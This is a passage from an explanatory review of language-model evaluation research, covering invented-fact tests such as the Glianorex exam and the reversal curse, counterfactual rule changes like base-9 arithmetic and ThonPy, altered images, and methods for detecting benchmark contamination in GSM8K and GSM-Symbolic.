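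The instructions also differed. Tighidet and colleagues told the models to use only the document. The prompt in *SynthWorlds* did not include this restriction, so stored knowledge could more easily cause errors when the names were real. Together with the scoring of alternative names, this might explain why models did worse with real names in *SynthWorlds*, rather than just no better.

No one has tested any of these explanations directly. A good test would be to reword the 100 Wikipedia introductions, keep the real names, and run *MemoReason* again. If the gap disappeared, familiar sentences would be the cause.

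### An exam about an organ that does not exist

Gu and colleagues could show that their invented questions were unanswerable without the documents because the models had to produce a name or a date. A multiple-choice format gives much weaker protection against models answering correctly without the documents. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* with the Glianorex, an organ that one of their physicians made up.

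The physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then used the textbook to write four-option exam questions, for a combined total of 488. The team also had the questions translated into French. The models tested had no access to the textbooks and so had no source for the answers. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

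The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who tried 100 of the English questions each scored 27%, and reported that they had mostly been guessing.

To find out how the models found the right answers, Griot and colleagues removed the questions and showed DeepSeek-V3, another language model, only the four options. It still chose correctly 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% with the question and the 25% expected from guessing. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes preferred the most specific option because exam writers tend to make the right answer specific. At other times it reasoned from real medicine, for example, assuming that an autoimmune disease of the Glianorex would behave like other autoimmune diseases. It also made up facts about the organ, which usually led to a wrong answer.

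Reasoning by analogy with real diseases is less worrying than picking the option that looks most like an exam answer, which has no value outside exams. A good doctor would use roughly the same kind of analogy with a newly discovered organ. The overall score doesn't show how much each strategy contributed, but the result without the questions suggests that picking exam-like answers contributed a good deal.

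The study's main weakness is that language models wrote the questions. A model that writes one true option and three false ones may leave clues in the phrasing that other models can detect. Griot and colleagues used two different models to write the questions, and argue that any leftover bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, given how badly the physicians did. But physicians would also do badly if only language models could detect the clues. A repeat with questions written by experienced human examiners would be more convincing.

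Models that scored higher on MedQA, a set of real medical exam questions, also tended to score higher on the Glianorex exam. MedQA scores account for about 60% of the variation in Glianorex scores between models. Models may therefore earn some of their marks on real medical exams through skill at taking exams, although a generally stronger model would probably do better on both.

### Invented facts planted by training

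In all these tests, the invented facts are either given in the prompt or not given to the model at all. A third option is to put them in the model's weights by fine-tuning, which is training a finished model further on a small set of new texts. The researcher then knows exactly which facts the model has learned, in what wording and order, and can test what else it can do with them.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, to test whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They trained the model on 30 phrasings of each fact. In one set of facts, the description always came before the name. After training, the largest version of GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could describe the person from the name only 0.1% of the time. When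 it had learned facts with the name first, it never produced the correct name from the description, and it gave that name no higher probability than a random one.

The way models are trained helps explain why they can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. Each adjustment makes "Uriah Hawthorne" more probable after "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is", but does nothing to make *Abyssal Melodies* more probable after "Uriah Hawthorne". The models can infer the reverse of a statement they are shown, since GPT-4 did so easily when the fact was in the prompt.

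A test with real celebrities gave a similar but less conclusive result. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son. The result is less conclusive because Berglund and colleagues didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, an uncertainty that invented facts remove.

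Later work has trained models to answer the reversed questions, but has not fully solved the problem. Some training methods hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in using the words on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that these methods work only if training makes the model predict the name it will later have to produce. Their measurements also suggest that the model stores the two directions separately. A correct answer to the reversed question may therefore show that the model has learned two facts rather than inferred one from the other. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that training a model to think before it answers partly succeeded on the invented celebrities. Plain fine-tuning failed even with many attempts, and putting the facts in the prompt still worked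 best.

Models also struggle to combine two invented facts, at least when they can't write out the steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate text, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training covered 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them it also included a question combining the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, to show the models what to do. The other 243 pairs served as the test. The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also did well on the combined questions when they could first write down the linking fact, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

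The skill of combining facts in writing seems to carry over from invented to real material. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), models trained on made-up worlds, with rewards for correct answers, improved on several sets of questions with real names, including the real half of *SynthWorlds*. According to the paper, though, the models may have become better at combining facts they had already memorised, rather than learning a general skill.

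Balesni and colleagues found evidence that their models failed because of the artificial way in which they had learned the facts, rather than because they can't combine facts without written steps. Models scored above chance when the two facts appeared in the same training text or together in the prompt. They could also combine the facts when only the first was invented. For instance, Llama-3-8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name the creator of that language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without written steps. It could recall only about 65% of the real facts involved, so it could not have scored much above 65%. Balesni and colleagues warn that fully invented facts can make a model look less capable than it is, just as familiar facts can make it look more capable.

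Silent two-step reasoning is hard for models to learn in ordinary training as well. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that it barely emerges in a model with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens of text, and that 500 tokens of background material remove most of the advantage over guessing. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on invented facts. A standard model answered almost none of the two-step questions whose linking entity (Hay, in the example above) had not appeared in a two-step question during training. A modified model that passes the linking entity to a second round of processing could answer nearly all of them, but only when it was trained to predict just the answers. When it was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, its accuracy rose and then declined.

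The newest result, from November 2026, attributes much of the problem to fine-tuning. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught a model that a person named Lena Hart had become a citizen of a new country. The model could name the new country, but when asked about the head of state of her country, it answered as if she were still a citizen of the old one. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, one after another. Shi found that fine-tuning stores the new fact near the end of the stack, where it affects the word the model produces. To identify the head of state, however, the model uses the country stored in the middle layers, which is still the old one.

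Balesni and colleagues had suspected something similar. They tried and failed to force the first fact into the lower layers and the second into the upper ones, and guessed that a name stored as an answer is in the wrong form to start the next lookup. Shi's method stores the fact in the form that the next lookup uses. With it, models combined newly learned facts more often than facts from their original training, and the method also worked on Balesni's test. The earlier failure with Russ and Hay is therefore better evidence of how fine-tuning stores a fact than of whether a model can reason with invented facts.

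## What happens when the rules of a familiar task are changed?

New names stop a model from recalling facts about the old ones, but it can still use any routine it has learned. Evaluators test the routine itself by changing a rule it depends on. Models from 2023 did much worse under changed rules, even when their answers to a simpler question showed that they had understood the change. By 2025 the best models coped well with changed rules in short programs, though not in long ones. Models from 2026 still often miscount the legs of an animal in an altered picture.

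### One sum in two number bases

Wu and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on a task under its default rules, such as base 10 for addition, with its accuracy under changed rules. If the two versions are about equally hard, a drop in accuracy suggests that the model has overfitted to the default rules, meaning that it relies on a routine that works only under them.

In base 10, the right-hand column of 46 + 35 adds up to eleven, which is one ten and one left over, so you write 1 and carry 1. The left-hand column is then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 81.

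In base 9, the right-hand column still adds up to eleven, but eleven is one nine and two left over. You write 2 and carry 1, the left-hand column is again 8, and the answer is 82. Converting to base 10 confirms this. 46 in base 9 is forty-two, 35 is thirty-two, and their sum is seventy-four, which is eight nines and two.

A model with a base-10 habit will answer 81, which looks perfectly plausible. In other sums the habit gives itself away. For 46 + 43 it produces 89, which is not a number in base 9 at all because the digit 9 doesn't exist there. (The correct answer is 100.)

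Some mistakes in an unfamiliar base don't come from this habit. In an example from *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 had to add 411 and 421200 in base 5. The right answer is 422111, and ordinary addition would give 421611. The model answered 422211, so it had carried roughly as base 5 requires but got one digit wrong.

A model might also fail because it did not understand the changed rule, which Wu and colleagues use the comprehension check to detect. For arithmetic, they ask the model which number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9, so a model that answers 20 has at least registered the new base. If it passes the check but still fails at addition, it is less likely to have failed because it misunderstood the instructions.

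### Eleven tasks and their changed rules

Wu and colleagues built eleven such tasks:

- Arithmetic: add two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16.
- Programming (two tasks): predict what a program prints, or write a program, in ThonPy, the version of Python that counts from one.
- Grammar: find the main subject and verb of an English sentence with a rearranged word order, as in "anna john saw".
- Logic: judge whether a conclusion follows from premises that contradict common sense.
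- Space: give the coordinates of objects in a room after the compass directions have moved.
- Drawing: write code that draws an object upside down or on its side.
- Music (two tasks): find the finger positions for a chord on a retuned guitar or ukulele, and name a note of a famous tune in an unusual key.
- Chess: decide whether a four-move opening is legal when knights and bishops have swapped starting places.
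- SET, a card game: complete a set of three cards when the rule for one feature is different.

They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all from 2023. None is a reasoning model in the current sense, but the team ran most tasks both with and without asking the model to think step by step. The table gives the arithmetic accuracy of three of the models, in per cent.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
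|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4, comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5, comprehension check | 96.5 | 77.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude 1.3, step by step | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
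| Claude 1.3, comprehension check | 64.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 77.5 |

GPT-4 usually counted correctly in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. The gap was even clearer for GPT-3.5 in base 8, which scored 96.5% on the counting check and 12.6% on the sums. Claude 1.3 failed about half the counting checks in base 9, so its score of 0.9% on the sums may partly result from misinterpreting base 9.

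The base-9 sums were slightly harder in that every one required carrying, because Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. Their base-10 sums had no such restriction. But GPT-4 made almost no mistakes in base 10, with or without carrying, so the extra carrying can't explain much of the gap.

In Python, which counts from zero, `"qrstu"[4]` gives the letter *u*. In ThonPy, an invented version of Python that counts from one, it gives *t*. GPT-4 answered 91% of simple checks like this one correctly. On 113 test cases from longer programs, where the two languages give different outputs, its accuracy fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in ThonPy. It did better at writing code, where its success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5% on problems for which an ordinary Python solution would fail in ThonPy.

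GPT-3.5 had a similar drop in accuracy at predicting outputs, from 54.0% to 10.6%, but it passed only 26% of the checks. Because it mostly hadn't grasped the new rule, the drop is weak evidence about its ability to apply it. The check is also a less direct test of understanding here than in arithmetic because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, answering it already requires running a small program.

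In chess, GPT-4 judged 87.8% of openings correctly from the normal starting position and 53.6% with the knights and bishops swapped, where guessing would score 50%. It could name the new squares of the swapped pieces every time. Every opening in the test is legal from exactly one of the two positions, so a model that ignored the swap and judged openings as before would have scored about 12%. GPT-4 was evidently not just applying the usual rules. It seems to have responded to the change without being able to work out the consequences.

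### Is the changed task simply rarer, or harder?

Wu and colleagues argue that a good learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it under new conditions, much as physicists use mathematics to make predictions about universes unlike ours. This is their answer to the possible objection that the result is trivial because a model has seen vastly more sums in base 10 than in base 9. They accept that the default version of a task is probably the most frequent in training, and they compare the gap in performance they found to the familiar one between training data and test data.

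A changed rule can also make the task harder for anyone. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 are on average a little longer. Someone asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it. Wu and colleagues concede that they could not always match the difficulty of the original and changed tasks, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For the tunes, they answer that needing the extra step may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. They did not test people on the changed tasks, though they expect people would manage given enough time.

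Some of their own results separate rarity from difficulty better than this exchange does. Base 8 is further from base 10 than base 9 is and isn't obviously easier to add in, but it is much more common in computing. When GPT-4 answered immediately, it scored 82% in base 8 and 23% in base 9. The compass task offers a comparison even more closely matched in difficulty. Swapping north with south is exactly as hard as swapping east with west, yet GPT-4 scored 98% with the normal directions, 71% with north and south swapped, and 23% with east and west swapped. The vertical axis points up in some graphics programs and down in others, so the north–south swap has many precedents in GPT-4's training data, while left and right are rarely swapped.

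Rarity could therefore be the main cause of these differences, but difficulty can't be. That fits the claim of overfitting, but it doesn't mean GPT-4 lacked the general procedure. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, its accuracy rose from 39% to 88% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8. Wu and colleagues think more examples are unlikely to close the gap completely because the gains were levelling off, although in base 11 the last doubling of examples still added seven percentage points. They also found that whatever made the default version harder, such as longer numbers, usually made the changed version harder too, and that stronger models usually did better on both. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, which seems right. Researchers have had much the same argument over letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet.

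### Programs whose symbols change meaning

Wu and colleagues changed one convention of Python, but in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed what most of a language's symbols mean. This has a precedent in ordinary programming, since several popular languages let a programmer redefine "+" for a particular kind of object.

They used a small programming language based on C and gave models its complete rules in a formal notation. Each rule describes one kind of step, such as how to evaluate a sum or store a value in a variable. The main task was to predict the final value of every variable. In one altered version, familiar symbols trade meanings, so "+" subtracts, "−" adds, "<" means "greater than", and "and" and "or" are swapped. In another, the operations keep their usual meanings but are written with letters from the Caucasian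 Albanian script, which is rarely found in text.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also ran a comprehension check, in which models had to match each formal rule with its description in plain English. Most of the eleven models scored close to 100% under all versions of the rules.

The next table shows how often six of the models correctly predicted the final values on 162 short programs that people had adapted from programming exercises. Each cell has two percentages because the team wrote the rules in two notations. The first is for a notation that describes execution in larger steps, and the second is for one that breaks it into the smallest possible steps.

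| Model | Ordinary meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 93 / 95 | 21 / 3 | 72 / 77 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, step by step | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |

The first five are reasoning models, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the gap on short programs had nearly disappeared. The others did worse when a familiar symbol had a new meaning than when the symbol itself was new. Llama-3.3 kept more than half of its accuracy with the strange letters and almost none with the swapped signs. If unfamiliarity alone were the problem, the strange letters should have reduced accuracy more, particularly as they also break into more tokens, an effect the team examined in a separate control.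 The pattern suggests that the usual meaning of "+" interferes with the one in the prompt.

With swapped meanings, QwQ scored 71% in one notation and 7% in the other, although the changed rules were the same and it could match them to their descriptions. A model that passes a comprehension check can evidently still fail to apply the rules.

Longer programs brought the gap back even for the best model. On programs of about 100 lines, which a language model had translated from C++, swapping the meanings lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94% to 85% in the larger-step notation. On randomly generated programs with a median of almost 800 lines, Gemini's score fell from 69% to 26%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 51% to 14%. The random programs contain far more code than the translated ones, with conditions and loops nested several levels deep, so a model has more chances to misread a condition. They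 take only slightly more steps to run (a median of 190 against 180). Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models to record every rule applied and every intermediate state. Only four models ever produced a correct record, and the best score was 35%. They treat this as evidence that models struggle to follow supplied rules over many steps. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% in the larger-step notation whether the meanings were ordinary, swapped or attached to new symbols, and did slightly better with altered rules in the other notation. The unfamiliarity of the rules therefore does not explain its low scores on this task.

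### Reasoning models in base 7

The newest arithmetic results come from October 2026. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight freely downloadable reasoning models on addition and multiplication in base 10 and base 7, using numbers of one to ten digits. The models ranged from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights to gpt-oss-120b. Each model attempted every problem 32 times, and the base 7 prompt included instructions on when to carry.

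Every model solved every base 10 addition problem at least once. Multiplication in base 7 was the hardest of the four combinations, with an average of 40% of problems unsolved after 32 attempts. The results varied a lot with the length of the numbers. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, the unsolved share rose from 6% with three-digit numbers to 74% with four-digit numbers.

A low score on the first attempt didn't always mean a model couldn't do the task. The smallest DeepSeek model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt, but 98% within 32 attempts. It could evidently carry out the procedure, though very unreliably. But it never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits.

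The multiplication results may understate the models' ability to reason, for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues limited every answer to 10,240 tokens, and attempts at multiplication in base 7 used 7,391 on average, so some of the failures were probably answers that reached the limit before they were finished. Second, multiplication depends on a memorised table. In base 7, six times five is 42, and anyone who knows only the base 10 table has to convert products like this one. Long multiplication is therefore harder in base 7 than in base 10 for people too, and addition is a fairer comparison.

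### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

A picture can also break a familiar pattern, for example by showing a bird with three legs. Researchers call such pictures counterfactual images and use them to test vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The prompt normally doesn't mention the change, and it doesn't need to, because counting works the same way however many legs there are. Only a model that relies on how many legs birds usually have should miscount.

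Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a leg to animals, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and stars or stripes to national flags. They also removed or replaced one piece on a chessboard, and added or removed a row or column on a Go or Sudoku board. Five leading models of the time, including the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unmodified pictures correctly. They averaged 17% accuracy on the altered pictures, and about 76% of their answers were the number that was right for the unmodified picture. They were right about three-legged birds 1% of the time.

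Two further experiments suggest that recognising the subject is part of the problem. Accuracy rose by 21 points when Vo and colleagues removed the background, and fell by 2 to 6 points when they wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture. On a subset of the questions, accuracy increased with the length of the reasoning up to a peak of about 40%, then declined. Harder pictures may also lead a model to write more, so the decline needn't mean that longer reasoning causes mistakes.

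Newer models do better, but the gap is still wide. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures made by an image generator. The pictures in each pair differ in one countable feature, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The models answered four-option questions with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the normal pictures (96.9%) but got 47.5% on the altered ones, where the smaller Gemma-4-31B got 64.6%.

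People scored 98.9% on the original pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, so the altered pictures are hardly any harder to count. This answers the objection about difficulty much better than a change of number base does. The human figures are majority votes of 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds. An individual would probably score somewhat lower, but not by enough to explain the models' 42-point drop.

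The mistakes also suggest that models rely on prior knowledge, rather than that their perception is poor. On altered pictures, 77% of wrong answers were the familiar number. Models gave it far more often when a part was missing, as with a three-legged dog, than when there was an extra one. Replacing a name like "parrot" in the question with "animal" made almost no difference, so the picture alone is enough to prompt the familiar number. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points, which fits this explanation, although the effect is small.

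Telling the models that some images were altered, and that they should count only what they saw, also added just 4.3 points, so the lack of a warning was not the main cause of their errors. Turning on reasoning in four of the open models helped about as little, raising accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points.

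## Can small changes to known problems reveal a contaminated benchmark?

Small changes can reveal contamination, but a drop in score is weaker evidence of it than it seems. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare their models. If a model has stored the published questions and their answers, it should do better on them than on new questions of equal difficulty. Evaluators therefore write matching questions, or change the names and numbers in the old ones, and check whether the score falls.

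A model can also score lower on the changed questions for reasons other than contamination. The new questions may be harder, for example because they contain larger numbers. The developer may have trained the model on many similar questions, or released whichever version did best on the benchmark, without training on the benchmark itself. The model may also answer the original question instead of the changed one. With only a hundred questions, a difference of several points can easily be luck.

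### A newly written twin of GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, published by OpenAI in 2021, that take only a few steps of basic arithmetic. In one, the solver has to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. By June 2024 the best models scored above 95%, so the studies that used GSM8K to look for contamination that year are now mostly of historical interest, but they are still good examples of what a test for contamination needs.

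*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote for the data company Scale AI without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that also took that many. Other people then solved the new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team dropped it if their answers didn't match the writer's. This step and a quality audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team removed another 170 to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K.

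People could hardly tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. Given four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new set is probably no harder. The team also tested two models whose training data predate GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. That check is much weaker, because GPT-2 solved under 1% of either set, so its score could hardly have been lower on GSM1k.

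The table shows accuracy for six of the roughly sixty models and the gap between the two sets under each of two prompts. The first prompt includes worked examples from GSM8K, and the second uses examples from elsewhere and a different answer format.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Gap, first prompt (points) | Gap, second prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
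| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

If a model solves about half the problems in sets of this size, a gap of around four points or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gap was eight points, and several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size. But some gaps depend heavily on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second. The scoring software counts answers in an unexpected format as wrong, which probably explains the low score and may have hidden a gap.

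The strongest models of the time showed almost no gap between the two benchmarks when given the first prompt. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k, and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on GSM1k. Their training data may still have been contaminated, because a model that can solve any problem of this kind will score the same on both sets even if it has seen one of them. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no gap, and it seems unlikely that the company had kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone.

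A gap also does not show that a model can only recite. Phi-2 scored about six points lower on GSM1k, but it still solved half of the problems, none of which it could have seen.

### Does the model find the original text unusually probable?

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how probable each model found the GSM8K problems, using the average

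(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it, and *c* is the number of characters. Dividing by characters allows a comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently.

Models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order). This supports contamination as one cause, but there are exceptions. The base version of Mixtral-8x22B assigned the text the lowest probability of all the models and the instruction-trained version assigned it the highest, yet their gaps were almost the same. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Llemma, whose training data is public, assigned the text a high probability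 and had hardly any gap. Its developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, so a little contamination does not necessarily inflate a score.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Math-Shepherd may have learned the right solution steps indirectly, from a second model that graded its work during training. That would still be an unfair advantage on GSM8K, but searching the training data for GSM8K problems would not reveal it.

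### Fifty versions of the same question

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered existing problems instead of writing new ones. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and added rules to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a number to divide evenly. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, and ran 25 models on them.

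Most models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88.0% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain the drop, and hypothesised that the models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

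In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) showed that the variation in scores is unsurprising. If a model has a fixed 79% chance of solving any question, its scores on tests of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.79 × 0.21), or about 4.1 points. The standard deviation for Gemma2-9B was lower, at 3.0 points, probably because all 50 tests use the same templates.

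They then tested the drop itself and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions of the problems, while one did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful. For Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, Mirzadeh and colleagues list exactly the same average and spread on the new problems as for the instruction-trained version of each model, so one row may be a copy of the other. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled seven models, one from each family, the evidence for a drop was weak (p = 0.047 with the largest models and 0.078 with the smallest).

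The new versions may also be harder. One original problem has 62 toys in total, while its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on this template from 86.6% to 82.1%, which is close to the model's overall drop. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimated effect was under one point. This is only one template, but it shows that a model could set up every calculation correctly and still lose several points.

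In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who understands a question should get every version of it right, so it is wrong to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. Their reply holds only if arithmetic slips are very rare. They believe this is true of people, but it is less obvious for the smaller models.

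The re-analysis treats the original and altered questions as unrelated, and with only 100 originals it could easily miss a real drop of five points. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the models, used a statistical method that allows each template its own level of difficulty, and found a significant change for eight. The altered questions had larger numbers overall, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. In five of the eight, the effect also disappeared whenever the team reworded the worked examples in the prompt. For the remaining two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the team could find no explanation except patterns learned in training.

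All of these models are small. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports results for larger ones on another set of altered GSM8K problems. Scores fell by 4.8% for Llama 3.1 405B and 2.8% for GPT-4.1, both more than chance would readily explain, while Grok 3's drop of 1.1% could be chance. When the altered problems were filtered most strictly, all five models in the comparison dropped by between 12% and 14%. The size of the drop evidently depends a great deal on which altered problems an evaluator keeps.

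### Adding a detail that does not matter

The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding an irrelevant clause. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. With such clauses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of the reasoning model o1-preview fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. The drop remained significant for all 25 models in the re-analysis by Ivanova and colleagues.

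But the drop may not be a failure of reasoning. People rarely mention a detail for no purpose, so a model could reasonably guess that the small kiwis are not supposed to count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new test of this, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses. The original drop reappeared when all of them were included. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were irrelevant and kept only 117, such as a discount on 50 or more anchors when the customer buys fewer. With these clauses, the three models tested lost between zero and two points, which could be chance. They included the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the drop did not disappear just because models had improved.

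Language models judged the clauses, which is a weakness. GPT-5.5 may have marked a clause as ambiguous because it is the kind that confuses language models. A second model judged 36% of the clauses irrelevant instead of 12%, and the drop was still close to zero, which slightly reduces this concern. Asking people to solve the same problems would be a better test. Even if a model fails when a clause is added, that doesn't show it had memorised the original problem.

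### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Changing only the numbers can also have a large effect on a problem that is not from a benchmark. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They used four pairs of numbers, none above 7, and asked each version at least 30 times.

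GPT-4 solved one version almost every time and another almost never. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also varied widely, averaging 59% and 51% across the versions, and most other 2024 models stayed below 40%. Random variation in the models' answers can't explain such large differences between versions, because with GPT-4's 60 attempts per version, the standard error is at most 6.5 points.

The team used three control problems to find out what the models were getting wrong. Each kept the first sentence of the original problem but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that almost always failed the original problem did well on all three, whatever the numbers. These models could therefore read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. The difficulty seems to lie in seeing the family from the brother's point of view,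 although that doesn't explain why the difficulty depends on the numbers.

This result weakens the case for contamination in other studies. If a model's accuracy on a problem can fall from nearly 100% to nearly 0% when only the numbers change, a lower score on an altered benchmark question does not necessarily mean that the model had memorised the original. But four sets of numbers are too few to show how common such extreme changes are, and Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems lack variety.

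The team also looked for contamination directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved the Alice problem almost perfectly but did badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. They suspected that the model's training data included the original problem, which they had published in May. That left very little time for it to be included, so the evidence is only suggestive. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still did poorly on the one with Alice and Bob. Training on a problem can therefore produce this pattern, but this doesn't establish that it did so for Claude.

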